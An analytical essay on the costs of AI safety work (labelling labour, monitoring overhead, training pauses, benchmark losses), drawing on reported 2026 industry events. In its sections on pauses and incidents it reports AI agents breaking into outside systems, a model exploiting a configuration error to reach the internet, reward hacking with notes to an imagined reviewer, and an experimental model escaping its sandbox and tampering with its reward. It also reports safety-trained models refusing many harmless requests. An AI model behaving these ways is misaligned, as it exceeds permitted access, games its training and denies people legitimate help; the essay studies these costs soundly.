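As a hypothetical example, if writing an answer took 20 minutes, ranking a set took 15 minutes, and contractor time cost $25 an hour, the two datasets would take about 12,600 hours and cost $315,000. Forty people working full time would finish in eight weeks. This estimate excludes screening, training and the contractors' work evaluating the finished models.

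### How much of Leike's estimate is labour

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that alignment cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. This includes RLHF software, hiring and managing labellers, compute, and researchers' time, but he doesn't give separate figures. Since the final training runs used only 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, most of the remaining cost was probably labour.

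How much depends on what made up GPT-3's own development cost. If g is Leike's percentage and k is the share of GPT-3's cost that went on pretraining compute, then:

share of alignment cost not spent on the final runs = (g − 1.8% × k) / g

| Share of GPT-3's cost spent on pretraining compute | If alignment cost 5% | If alignment cost 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 91% |
| 50% | 82% | 96% |

These percentages are upper limits for labour, because they also include experimental training runs. If the experiments used twice as much compute as the final runs, and GPT-3's whole cost was compute, labour could be almost none of a 5% total but would be about 73% of a 20% total. Leike's guess therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that InstructGPT's alignment tax was mostly labour.

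The percentage is also specific to GPT-3. Leike thinks aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. With the same effort, 5–20% would become 0.5–2% for a model that cost ten times as much as GPT-3. He adds that companies tend to spend more on aligning an expensive model, for example by giving it a larger team, so the share might not fall that far.

### Separating labels for safety from labels for helpfulness

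Only part of this labour belongs in the alignment tax, because a company that ignored safety would still pay people to teach its model to follow instructions. The safety part is:

safety labour = labour for the finished model − labour for an equally helpful model without safety work

The hours contractors spent ranking InstructGPT's outputs are difficult to divide into safety work and product work because one ranking could reflect helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together. The contractors' instructions also changed, which adds to the difficulty. When these aims conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluations they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

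Harm was also hard to label. At first, contractors marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer. Contractors instead marked narrower features, such as violent content or harmful advice, on the same form they used to record whether the answer followed the instructions.

The share of ranking work attributed to safety depends heavily on the accounting rule. Suppose that 3,000 of 33,000 rankings concern dangerous requests, and that contractors consider both safety and helpfulness in all 33,000. The share is 9% if an accountant counts only the rankings that a company without safety work would skip, and 50% if the accountant assigns half of every ranking to safety. The first rule fits the definition of an alignment tax better, because the company would have paid for the other 30,000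 rankings anyway.

Bai and colleagues made safety labelling easier to separate from other labelling by collecting separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. But some labels on harmless requests can also count as safety work. SAVeR² made a model refuse nearly half of the harmless requests in its tests, so Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless examples to correct it. A developer that had never taught the model to refuse wouldn't have needed those examples.

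### Replacing labellers with AI feedback

Developers can reduce this labour by having a language model judge the answers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an early version called constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trains the model to follow a set of written principles instead of relying on large amounts of human feedback.

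SAVeR², ThinkSafe and *Alignment Pretraining* all used language models to write, filter or score training data, though people checked some of the work. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 90–94% of the time for SAVeR², compared with 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, but the tasks were different, and choosing between two decent answers is harder than spotting a dangerous one.

The saving depends on how much checking remains. If an AI label costs a, a human label costs h, and people recheck a share q of the AI labels, then:

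cost per label = a + qh

If an AI label cost $0.02 and a human label cost $1 (both invented prices), having humans recheck 10% of the AI labels would raise the average cost to $0.12 per label. An AI label alone is 50 times cheaper than a human one, but the whole process would be only about eight times cheaper, and human labour would make up more than 80% of the remaining cost.

In spring 2026, Anthropic had too little human review for the reinforcement-learning environments it used to train its models. These environments are collections of tasks with automatic scoring, and some had flaws that let a model earn a high score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that automated monitors reviewed the environments, but a person had to decide on each one they flagged. Staff created environments faster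 than reviewers could deal with the problems. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

InstructGPT's contractors judged individual answers, whereas Anthropic's reviewers judged the systems that score answers. One mistake by a reviewer can affect every training example from an environment, so reviewing probably needs more skilled and more expensive people.

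### Engineers moved to safety and security

Companies now also report moving their own engineers to security and related work. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

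Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent two to three months on this, the total was 300 to 450 person-months, or 25 to 38 person-years. Counting only their salaries would leave out the features that went unbuilt.

Anthropic did this work partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its own staff were using many more autonomous agents. But some of the work would have been worthwhile without any concern for AI safety. Any software company has reasons to restrict access to customer data and retire old infrastructure, and "reliability" may mean keeping the product online. The effort therefore moved at most 150 product engineers to AI safety, and Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown.

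Another transfer followed in the autumn. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These people had been making models more capable or cheaper to run, so the transfer could slow capability research even if the company's wage bill stayed the same.

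### Time between pretraining and release

Leike reports that the nine-month process for aligning GPT-3 later shrank to about three months for "a pretty good model", because OpenAI could reuse data and software. The nine months therefore include one-off work. Labelling may have been a small part of that time. In the invented example above, the contractors' eight weeks would be about a fifth of the nine months.

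Both figures include time spent teaching the model to follow instructions, so neither measures only the delay due to safety. Leike also warns against assuming that the time will keep falling. When models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need new methods, such as AI-assisted evaluation, and new software for them.

Holding back a model that is otherwise ready is a more direct form of alignment tax. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. Anthropic also held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes Amodei as saying that this delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

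### Pauses during 2026

Most of the delays that companies reported in 2026 came earlier in development and stopped only part of the work.

| Date | Company | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded some reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | About a month |
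| Before 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least ten days |
| After 30 July | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| Until 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
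| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code execution again in a restricted form, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

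OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the pause covered only certain training and that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The second pause was wider and followed a September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The agents found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and OpenAI fixed them before restarting. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models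 Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier-model training, which could keep slowing research after the 11-day pause ended.

During this pause, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and to the need to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This could be the longest delay, but nobody can calculate its length without a new release date.

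Anthropic paused some testing and training in the summer after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its higher-risk training environments while it built a classifier to monitor them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

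The company next delayed pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training its next model. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

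### Converting delay into lost progress

A delay is easier to compare with a drop in benchmark scores if it is expressed as the progress a company would normally make in that time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year. For a delay of d days:

lost points = 14 × d / 365

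Two weeks comes to about 0.5 points.

Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete reliably, in terms of how long the task takes a person. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports Anthropic's estimate that this length doubles about every four months. If T is the doubling time in days, a delayed company's models fall short of the trend by:

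shortfall = 1 − 2^(−d/T)

With T at 122 days, a two-week delay gives a shortfall of about 8%. If the trend had reached 12-hour tasks, for example, the delayed company would be at about 11 hours.

| Delay | Lost points on Epoch's index | Shortfall in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.4 | 6% |
| 14 days | 0.5 | 8% |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 21% |
| Three months | 3.5 | 41% |
| Four months | 4.7 | 50% |

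All these figures are calculations, not measurements of the pauses' effects, and they assume that all progress stops during the delay and then resumes at the old rate. They also depend on the doubling time, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put at seven months in March 2025. That estimate would reduce the two-week shortfall from 8% to about 4%.

The same delay can also seem trivial when reported as half a point and substantial when reported as an 8% difference in task length, because the first scale counts points and the second measures a quantity that grows exponentially. Neither measures the loss in revenue. A customer may not notice an 8% difference, or may switch to a competitor whose model is just capable enough for a particular job.

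For a company in a race, a delay matters mainly in relation to the company's lead. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. If a competitor lost as much time, the lead wouldn't change, but customers of both companies would wait longer. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days and may have offset part of Anthropic's later delay.

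Investors' reactions are weak evidence of the delay's cost. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but index funds were also about to buy the stock. Before listing its shares, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes the financial pressure not to slow down, citing a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, which the leading companies will have to earn back.

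### When a pause costs less than its length

Stopping part of the work usually costs less than stopping all of it. If a pause lasts D days, s is the share of progress that depends on the paused work, and r is the share of the loss that the company later makes up, then:

effective delay = D × s × (1 − r)

If a two-week pause affects work responsible for 40% of progress, and the company later recovers a quarter of the loss, the effective delay is 4.2 days. That is about 0.2 points on Epoch's index, or 2% of task length. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei acknowledging that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's pretraining delay and would offset some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

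How much a pause delays a release also depends on what other work is under way. If a release needs six more weeks of training and ten more weeks of security work, done at the same time, a two-week pause in training doesn't delay it, because the security work still finishes last. If the security work needed only four weeks, the same pause would delay the release by two weeks.

Chips that would have run the paused job can do other work. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and compute for post-training. If the company had planned to do that anyway, the real delay was shorter than six weeks.

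Anthropic's 14-day wait should cost much less than a 14-day pause, since researchers can keep using the previous model. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, a wait of W days loses:

W × (1 − 1/k) days of progress at the faster rate

If a new model speeds up research by 10%, waiting 14 days to use it sets research back 1.3 days. Amodei wants a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which would set research back 5 to 8 days on the same assumption. The loss grows as models contribute more. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, doing without any AI for 14 days would lose almost seven days, but Anthropic's rule withholds only the newest model.

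A pause can also delay work for longer than it lasts. Engineers may need time to restart a run, and stricter rules may slow every later experiment. In August, after the two weeks had ended, OpenAI still had many jobs waiting to move to more secure systems.

### Whether incidents caused the delays

A pause after an incident is hard to count as an alignment tax, because too few safeguards beforehand may have caused some of the delay.

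OpenAI's August account supports that view. The company's monitoring had concentrated on frontier training runs and internal use of its best models, and did not cover all training and inference with tools. OpenAI spent much of the two-week pause extending the monitoring and strengthening the isolation of its research environments. If it had done this earlier, alongside ordinary training, it would still have needed the engineering work but might have avoided the pause.

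The Hugging Face incident was only one reason for the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that Astra played no part in the break-in. A delay that a safety policy requires for a more dangerous model is an alignment tax, even if no accident has happened. OpenAI's statements don't show how much of the two weeks was due to the policy and how much to the repairs.

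The 11-day pause is easier to attribute. It began when a model exploited a configuration error, and OpenAI spent the time finding and fixing other weaknesses, so most of the delay was due to inadequate containment. Earlier safety work could have saved time overall. In an invented example, safeguards take three days to install and reduce the chance of an 11-day pause from 50% to 10%. The expected delay is 5.5 days without them and 4.1 days with them (3 + 0.1 × 11), so the alignment tax is −1.4 days.

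Anthropic's work in February and April came before the summer's incidents. The company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking, including notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Some of these environments had broken tasks, which would have made training less effective, so a careful developer would have done part of this work even without safety concerns.

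An experiment gives some evidence of what the rest of the work achieved. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, misbehaved less. The comparison shows that flawed environments can cause serious misalignment, but it probably exaggerates the benefit of the freeze, because ordinary training would have mixed the flawed environments with many sound ones.

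The halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra is close to what Leike calls a time-to-deployment tax, because OpenAI had a capable model but did not consider its behaviour safe enough to sell. Anthropic's pretraining delay also fits the idea of giving up time for safety in advance, since Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it.

That delay is hard to verify, however. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October provides some supporting evidence, since it already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone something. To measure how much time it lost, an outsider would need its original schedule and a record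 of how it used its staff and chips in the meantime.

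## Whether the measurements are comparable and which costs dominate

Researchers and companies have measured alignment taxes in benchmark points, win rates, percentages of compute and days. The table lists ten of these measurements. The Gemma row shows a gain because the baseline's win rate is below 50%, which means the judging model chose the safer model's answers more often.

| Safety method | Baseline | Safety gained | Cost | Unit | Model size | Who measured |
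|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | GPT-3, pretrained | Labellers preferred its answers about 85% of the time | 18 | Points on SQuADv2 | 175 billion | OpenAI |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B, a reasoning model | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% | 31 | Points, average of three reasoning tests | 32 billion | Huang and colleagues |
| SafeChain | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% | 7 | Points, same three tests | 32 billion | Huang and colleagues |
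| SAVeR² | A DeepSeek reasoning model | Safe answers on StrongReject rose from 52% to 99% | 0.7 | Points, average of five capability tests | 7 billion | Sun, Liu and colleagues, its inventors |
| Gemma's safety training | Gemma with refusals removed | Unsafe answers in English fell by 78 points | 17.5% (a gain) | Baseline's win rate on sensitive but harmless requests | 27 billion | Yoon and colleagues |
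| Fable 5's classifiers | Mythos 5 | Not part of the test | 39 | Points on GPQA, refusals as failures | Undisclosed | Vals AI (baseline from Anthropic) |
| Filtering training data | Unfiltered model | Accuracy on biothreat questions fell from 43% to 35% | 0.83% | Pretraining compute | 6.9 billion | O'Brien and colleagues, its inventors |
| Removable parameters | Ordinary model | Biology as poor as with 1% of the baseline's compute | 5% | Training compute, inferred from lost general knowledge | 254 million | Shilov and colleagues, its inventors |
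| Monitoring | Same models, unmonitored | No figure given | About 20% | Monitored inference compute | Undisclosed | OpenAI |
| Second training pause | Uninterrupted training | Several escape routes closed | 11 | Days | Undisclosed | OpenAI |

### Why the rows can't be ranked

DirectRefusal's loss of 31 points and InstructGPT's loss of 18 are measured from different baselines. OpenAI started from a pretrained model, while Huang and colleagues started from a finished reasoning model. Qwen-32B-Instruct, the model s1.1-32B was built on, averaged 40.8% on the same three reasoning tests. Against that earlier baseline, DirectRefusal's loss is only 8 points, which is smaller than InstructGPT's.

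Formal definitions of the tax use different baselines. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the alignment tax as a drop from a pretrained model's score, although their experiments start from instruction-tuned models. Sun, Liu and colleagues define the safety tax as a drop from the reasoning model's performance before safety training, and count any gain as zero tax. Suppose a method gains five points on one test and loses five on another. The average tax is zero by the first definition, but 2.5 points if a researcher applies the second to each test separately.

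The DirectRefusal and SafeChain rows share a baseline and a set of tests, but not a level of safety. SafeChain lost far less accuracy and left far more harmful answers. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* allows for this with a ratio:

ratio = capability lost ÷ safety gained

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) counts a lower ratio as more efficient. DirectRefusal's ratio is 0.52 (30.9 ÷ 59.6) and SafeChain's is 0.24 (7.1 ÷ 29.6), so SafeChain looks about twice as efficient. But SafeChain might not be able to reduce harmful answers to 0.8% at the same rate, because the last few points of safety may require the largest losses of accuracy. The ratio can also mislead when safety hardly changes. With SafeChain, LIMO, another reasoning model, lost eight points of accuracy and its harmful score rose by one point, yet its ratio of −8 would count as extremely efficient.

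The percentages for filtering and monitoring have different denominators. If a developer used both on the same model, filtering would add 0.83% to pretraining compute once, while monitoring would add 20% to all the inference it covered. Monitoring would take more compute than filtering once monitored inference exceeded about 4% of pretraining compute (0.83 ÷ 20). Even two percentages of training compute can measure different things. The 0.83% for filtering is compute that the developer uses, whereas the 5% for removable parameters is an estimate of lost performance, converted into compute.

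SAVeR² has the smallest loss in points, but its figure excludes refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. The Gemma figure includes such refusals but excludes mathematics and coding. Yoon and colleagues attribute losses on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding to side effects of training, such as forgetting, rather than to active safety behaviour. Neither figure includes staff time or the difficulty of adding a new method to an existing training process, which *Alignment Pretraining* counts as part of the tax.

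### Researchers who test their own methods

In three of the ten rows, the team that invented the method also measured its alignment tax. That team chose the benchmarks, decided when to stop training and set up the competing methods. Even an honest team will usually spend more time tuning its own method than the competing ones.

The inventors' choice of comparison can also make a method look better than it is. *QA-LIGN* (2025) splits the reward used in safety training into separate parts and claims "virtually no cost" to core capabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its model scored 4.09% above an uncensored baseline. But DPO, an older method, produced nearly the same gain after 800 steps, with a score within 0.15% of the QA-LIGN model's. QA-LIGN needed only 100 steps, which may be an advantage, although a step of one method can take more compute than a step of another.

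Methods often do worse in a rival's experiments. Model averaging gave one of the best compromises in Lin and colleagues' tests, but when Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Qwen, it left the model much less safe than ordinary safety training did. SafeChain halved s1.1-32B's harmful answers, but in the ThinkSafe paper's tests it made Qwen3-4B less safe. These results aren't neutral either, because a rival may have chosen poor settings for the method.

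Companies have mixed incentives when they report these costs. A low monitoring overhead would reassure OpenAI's investors, while a high one would help convince regulators that the company takes safety seriously. Vals AI and Mercor sell neither Fable 5 nor its safeguards, so their tests are more independent, but they couldn't test the model without the safeguards.

### Matched safety and the trade-off curve

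A matched-safety comparison removes the problem of unequal safety. The researcher chooses a safety test and a target, such as 95% safe responses, trains a model with each method until it meets the target, and then compares the losses. For a method m and a safety level s:

tax(m, s) = baseline's capability − best capability m attains with safety of at least s

Some of Xie and colleagues' results happen to match in safety. Their s1.1-7B model gave 98.4% safe responses after training on either the STAR-1 or the R1-ACT dataset. Its reasoning average fell by 17 points with STAR-1 and by 37 with R1-ACT, so STAR-1 was clearly better at that level of safety. When the model had first rewritten the examples in its own words, the average fell by 14 points with STAR-1 and 16 with R1-ACT, at almost the same level of safety. Most of the difference between the datasets was therefore due to something that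 rewriting changed.

One safety target may not be enough, because the best method can depend on the level of safety. In this invented example, the baseline scores 70.

| Safe responses | Capability with method A | Capability with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 66 |
| 90% | 66 | 65 |
| 95% | 60 | 64 |
| 99% | 45 | 62 |

Each column is a trade-off curve. Method A has the lower tax up to 90% safety, but method B has the lower tax from 95%. If A's inventors reported only their result at 80% safety, a developer who needed 99% would choose the wrong method.

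Researchers draw such a curve by training at several strengths or saving copies of the model during training, then discarding any copy that another one beats on both safety and capability. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) applies this procedure to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with six saved copies of a Qwen model for each. The training was meant to make the model attach less importance to power, and the tax was the effect on the model's other values rather than lost skill. The two methods produced separate curves covering different combinations of gain and tax, which a single pair of final scores would not have shown.

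Few studies of the alignment tax have enough points to plot a curve of safety against losses. Wang, Yu and colleagues, in their survey of reasoning models, summarise Huang and colleagues as finding that better safety comes with larger losses. That is accurate for DirectRefusal and SafeChain, but these are two different datasets, each used at one strength. Xie and colleagues' model reached 98% safety on STAR-1 with only ten examples, so we can't infer a point in the middle of the curve from two heavily trained models.

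*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes defining the alignment tax at a matched level of safety. For each category of risk, researchers would fix a test and a tolerated rate of violations. They would also state the method, the starting model and the resource they are counting. The tax is then the capability lost in getting violations down to the tolerated rate, measured either on a fixed set of benchmarks or as the equivalent amount of training compute. This would deal with different baselines, unequal safety and unclear denominators, though researchers could still leave out costs.

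Two models that pass the same test may not be equally safe. For example, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks often succeeded against models that Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA. Under the proposed definition, a failure that the test misses adds nothing to the measured alignment tax, so a weak test makes every method's tax look small.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

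Matching also requires a safety test that measures something other than general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed that many safety benchmarks did not. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, a weighted combination of its capability benchmark scores, with weights chosen to make the models differ most. This score explained about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

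| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
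| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −88% |

By comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then describe the improvement as progress in safety.

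A safety test that tracks capability can make the alignment tax look negative when it isn't, because any training that makes the model more capable also seems to make it safer. InstructGPT's large gain on TruthfulQA may reflect capability rather than safety. A test that correlates strongly and negatively with capability has the opposite problem. If safety training damages a model, its safety score on WMDP may rise only because it can no longer answer the questions.

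Comparing one model before and after safety training reduces the first problem, since both versions have had the same pretraining. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated probabilities fit the outcomes. It may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on one model, but across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues still consider holding the model constant a weak safeguard, because later researchers tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend that researchers report how strongly every new safety test correlates with capability.

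*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined newer safety tests, designed for agents, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. The result depended on the method of scoring safety. R-Judge, for example, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16.

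R-Judge's official score, F1, also rewards a model that makes no judgement at all. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

When 52.7% of cases are dangerous, a model that calls every case dangerous gets an F1 of 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer who compares two methods at the same F1 might therefore be comparing a cautious model with one that calls everything dangerous.

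AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models and the second-lowest score on GPQA. Its safety score may be high partly because it tried harmful tasks and failed, although other weak models scored badly on safety.

Small samples can also make an alignment tax appear where none exists. Among the first seven models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested, those that did less of AgentHarm's harmful work tended to be worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

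In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks measure only safety, not usefulness. An agent that refused every task could do well on many of them.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety-testing procedure that developers apply consistently to leading models. For each defence result, they recorded both robustness and the reported loss of usefulness. They avoided comparing numbers from studies that measured different things. They recommend reporting capability, resistance to misuse and public disclosure separately instead of combining them into one safety score. Separate reporting would show a trade-off, but not how much capability a given gain in safety is worth.

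### Leike's common unit

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes converting lost performance into inference compute. If the safer model needs T% more compute per task to match the baseline's performance, the alignment tax is T%. For example, if the safer model always has to sample two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline's single answer, the tax is 100%.

His second example is a system that needs four samples on 10% of tasks, which he counts as a tax of 40%. By the convention of the first example, it should be 30%, because one of the four samples replaces the answer that the baseline would also have had to write:

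tax = share of tasks × (samples − 1)

The 40% would be correct if the system made an ordinary attempt first, discarded it and then drew four new samples.

Huang and colleagues' results on MATH500 show how the conversion works. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of solving each problem, and that a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. With n samples, the system solves this share of the problems:

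1 − (1 − p)^n

SafeChain lowered the score from 91.6% to 87.4%. Two samples per problem would raise it to 98.4%, so drawing a second sample on 38% of the problems would restore the original score, a compute tax of 38%. DirectRefusal lowered the score to 48.8%, and restoring it would take an average of 3.8 samples per problem, a tax of about 280%. DirectRefusal's loss is ten times SafeChain's in points, but only about seven times in compute.

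The conversion also depends on the baseline score. If the baseline had scored 50%, the same 4.2-point loss would have been a tax of only 17%, because a second attempt helps more when the first one often fails. Actual taxes would be higher than the calculated ones because some problems are much harder than others and checkers make mistakes.

The tax can also be negative in this unit. Leike reports that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The smaller model uses less than 1% as much compute per token, so by this measure its alignment tax was about −99%. He notes that the comparison doesn't account for content restrictions.

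Sampling can't make up for some losses. If a model has lost its knowledge of biology or a classifier blocks the question, p is zero and more samples don't help. Sampling also doesn't help much when the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which preference training makes more likely. For a poem or a piece of advice, there may be no reliable way to pick the best sample. The unit also can't measure labour or delay.

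### One-off and recurring costs

Let D be a developer's one-off cost, for labelling and safety training for example, and I the amount it spends on inference over the model's life. If a safeguard such as monitoring covers a share m of that inference and has an overhead of o, the recurring cost is o × m × I. It exceeds the one-off cost when:

I > D / (o × m)

Suppose the safeguard covers all inference and its overhead is 20%, OpenAI's estimate for monitoring. If the one-off cost is 10% of the training cost, the overhead matches it when inference spending reaches half the training cost (0.10 ÷ 0.20). The table shows this break-even point as a multiple of the training cost, for a 20% overhead.

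| One-off cost, as a share of training cost | All inference covered | 25% covered | 5% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 20 |

The 1.8% is the compute for InstructGPT's final alignment runs, and the range from 5% to 20% is Leike's guess for the whole effort. A safeguard with an overhead of 1% would make every figure in the table 20 times larger, so the one-off overhead of alignment could exceed a light classifier's running overhead for a long time.

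Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of actual spending. According to the company's registration statement, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Suppose the rest went to development, one-off safety work took 10% of that, and Anthropic monitored all paid inference at OpenAI's 20% overhead. For every $100 of compute spending in 2025, monitoring would have cost up to $7.60 and one-off work at least $6.20. In the first half of 2026, monitoring would have cost up to $5.40 and one-off work at least $7.30, so one-off work would have cost more.

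But "everything else" includes inference for free users and Anthropic's own staff. If a third of the remaining $73 in 2026 went on this inference and Anthropic monitored it too, monitoring would cost about $10.30 and one-off work $4.90. The published accounts therefore don't show whether monitoring or one-off work costs more.

### Adding lost capability and delay

Lost capability and delay reduce revenue. Let R be the revenue from a model over the L days it is on sale, and let v be the share lost because safeguards make the product worse. If the release is d days late, customers may keep paying for the previous model, so only a share g of the revenue for those days is lost. The total cost is then roughly:

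total = D + (o × m × I) + (v × R) + (g × R × d / L)

In an invented example, a company spends $100 million on training and $100 million on inference, and earns $300 million in a year. One-off safety work costs $10 million, monitoring adds 20% to the cost of a quarter of inference, and safeguards reduce revenue by 1%. The release is two weeks late, and the company loses half of its revenue for those two weeks. Each later row changes only what its label describes. All costs are in millions of dollars.

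| Case | One-off work | Monitoring | Lost capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| All inference monitored | 10 | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Safeguards drive away 10% of revenue | 10 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
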